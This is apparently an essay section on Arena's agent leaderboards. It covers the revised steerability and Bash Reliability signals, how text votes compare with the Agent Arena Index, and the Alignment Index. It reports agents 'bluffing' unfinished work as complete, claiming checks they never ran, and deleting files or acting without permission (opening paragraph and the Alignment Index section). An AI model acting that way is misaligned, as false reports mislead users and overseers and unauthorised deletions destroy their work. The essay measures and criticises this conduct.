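Users can also approve unfinished work. Arena found that agents that left part of a job undone sometimes presented the result as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may press "approve", just as an Arena voter may choose a confident answer that contains an error.

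### Two signals with the wrong incentive

In autumn 2026 Arena changed two of the signals because they had been rewarding the wrong thing.

Until 30 September, steerability measured only how well a model responded when a user corrected it. Making more mistakes gave a model more chances to pass, and it got no credit for getting things right the first time. For example, if agent A was corrected twice in 100 turns and fixed one of the mistakes, it scored 50%. If agent B was corrected 20 times in 100 turns and fixed 16 of the mistakes, it scored 80%, although A needed far fewer corrections. Arena now evaluates every turn that it can judge, so A's 98 turns without a correction count in its favour. Repeated corrections count more heavily against an agent than a single correction that it resolves at once.

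According to Arena, the newest leading models needed fewer corrections than others, so the old rule had understated their advantage for almost four months.

The signal for failed commands had the same flaw. It measured how many turns an agent took to recover after an error, so a session without errors earned no credit. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the failure. The simple rules for detecting errors sometimes flagged a correct test or an empty search result.

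On 12 October Arena replaced this signal with one called Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command. A judge model now looks at the purpose and outcome of each command and decides whether the agent made a mistake. That decision should be easier than choosing the better of two essays, because the command line returns an error message or a result. But Agent Arena, too, now relies partly on a judge model. Arena acknowledged that many models' positions had shifted.

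These corrections show that a behavioural signal can seem sensible and still be a poor measure of usefulness. It is good for an agent to recover well from mistakes, but a person with a job to do would rather it made fewer. Arena deserves credit for publishing the flaw and explaining the fix.

On 18 November Arena replaced the whole leaderboard with the Agent Arena Index, saying this would make the scores clearer (Arena, 2026). The index's four signals, as listed in December, were Task Completion, Praise vs Complaint, Steerability and Bash Reliability.

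### Does Agent Arena agree with the voters?

Six models were in the top 15 of both leaderboards in the same configuration. This table compares their text scores from 22 November with the agent scores that Arena (2026) published on 6 December:

| Model | Text score | Agent Arena Index | Task Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 | 1,307 | 1,289 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 | 1,231 | 1,241 |
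| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 | 1,315 | 1,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | 1,280 | 1,238 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 | 1,432 | 1,333 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 | 1,273 | 1,256 |

For these six models, the text leaderboard predicted the Agent Arena Index ranking about as well as chance. The two rankings put seven of the 15 pairs of models in the same order and eight in the opposite order. The two Claude Fable models have equal rounded text scores, so this count uses their printed order. The count is the same with Task Completion alone in place of the Index.

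The six text scores are within 25 points of one another, so some disagreement is inevitable, and chance could account for several of the smaller gaps. But chance in the votes cannot explain why Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 201 points on the agent index while trailing it by 18 with voters.

The type of task explains part of this, since most text battles are short chats and most agent sessions are not. Restricting both leaderboards to programming makes the tasks more alike, but the leaderboards still disagree. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on about 1.1 million agent sessions, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first by 107 points. On the same day, Arena's text ranking for software and IT prompts, based on 3.1 million votes, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first by one point. The voters saw an explanation or a piece of code, while the agents' users either got a working program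 or didn't.

An earlier Agent Arena chart also shows a large gap between two models that chat voters barely distinguished. In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, GPT-6 Astra (Max) had an effect of +15.15%, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a cheaper model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had +3.74%. On the text leaderboard, MiMo had 1,481 points. GPT-6 Astra was outside the top 15, so it had at most 1,493 points, and a 12-point lead over MiMo would mean winning only 51.7% of their battles.

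The agent index also depends on which signals Arena includes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) by 73 points on the index but by 21 on Task Completion. If the two scales are comparable, most of Fable 5.2's lead comes from praise, steerability and error-free commands rather than from finishing more tasks.

Time also matters, but the index doesn't measure it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1,359 at its maximum reasoning setting, where it takes 20.7 minutes per task, and 1,280 at its high setting, where it takes 5 minutes. Someone who wants a quick draft might well get more done with the lower-scoring setting.

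Besides the model, an agent includes a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In September 2026 Arena tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses and found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. Agent Arena ranks models within Arena's own harness, so someone who uses a different one may see different results.

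### The Alignment Index

Some failures harm users only after they have left satisfied. For example, an agent may report a check it never ran, or delete a file that the user will not look for until a month later. Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, covers such failures. Its signals include unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task.

The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not performed.

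Models that scored high for reliability were not always popular. Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth on the text leaderboard in November, but Grok 4.7, which Arena had added to that leaderboard in September, was outside the top 15. Grok 4.7 was also outside the top 15 of the Agent Arena Index in December, so a model can evidently be among the most honest about its work without being among the best at it.

The Alignment Index measures a necessary part of usefulness, not all of it. An agent that does very little, and says so, would commit few of these failures. The rarest and worst failures are also hard to compare across models, because 90,000 sessions split among 27 models is only about 3,300 each on average. An agent that deletes something important once in every 1,000 sessions would do so about three times in a sample that size, but the count could easily range from zero to seven by chance, so two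 models with equal risk could look very different.

Agent Arena's signals don't track what happens to the work after the session ends. They can show that a user downloaded a financial model, but not whether the user's company made a better decision with it. Agent Arena also has no comparison group working without AI, so it can rank agents but not measure how much any of them helps. Still, it comes much closer to measuring usefulness than the text leaderboard does, because it assigns models at random to users who bring real jobs and react to finished work.

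### The case for the votes

Arena's votes have an advantage over almost every other measure because people judge answers to their own questions. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, participants acted out scenarios that doctors had written, and GDPval's experts judged work on tasks that other people had set. Someone who asks Arena for a letter to their landlord knows the landlord and the history of the dispute, so they can judge better than any outside expert whether the letter suits the situation. For advice, explanations and everyday writing, there may be no later result to measure, and satisfying the reader is a large part of the model's task.

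Voters also favor applications that work better when they can see the difference. In November 2026 Arena described a method called Interaction-as-a-Judge, in which an AI agent opens an application that a model has built and tries to use it. Arena then trained a model with rewards based only on these trials, not directly on human preferences. The model's score rose by 50 Arena points, equivalent to winning about 57% of battles against the earlier version.

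This result comes from software that people can try on screen, where faults are easy to find. It does not carry over to legal arguments or medical answers, whose faults voters often miss.

Large gaps in the votes also match the agent results better than small gaps do. Beam 1.0 501B, an open model, was 117th on the text leaderboard in November and 65th of 76 on the Agent Arena Index in December. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super was 149th and 72nd. Voters had placed both models far below the leaders, and people who gave them real work had much worse experiences with them than with the leaders. In Merali's trials, translators and consultants likewise did better work, or finished sooner, with substantially stronger models.
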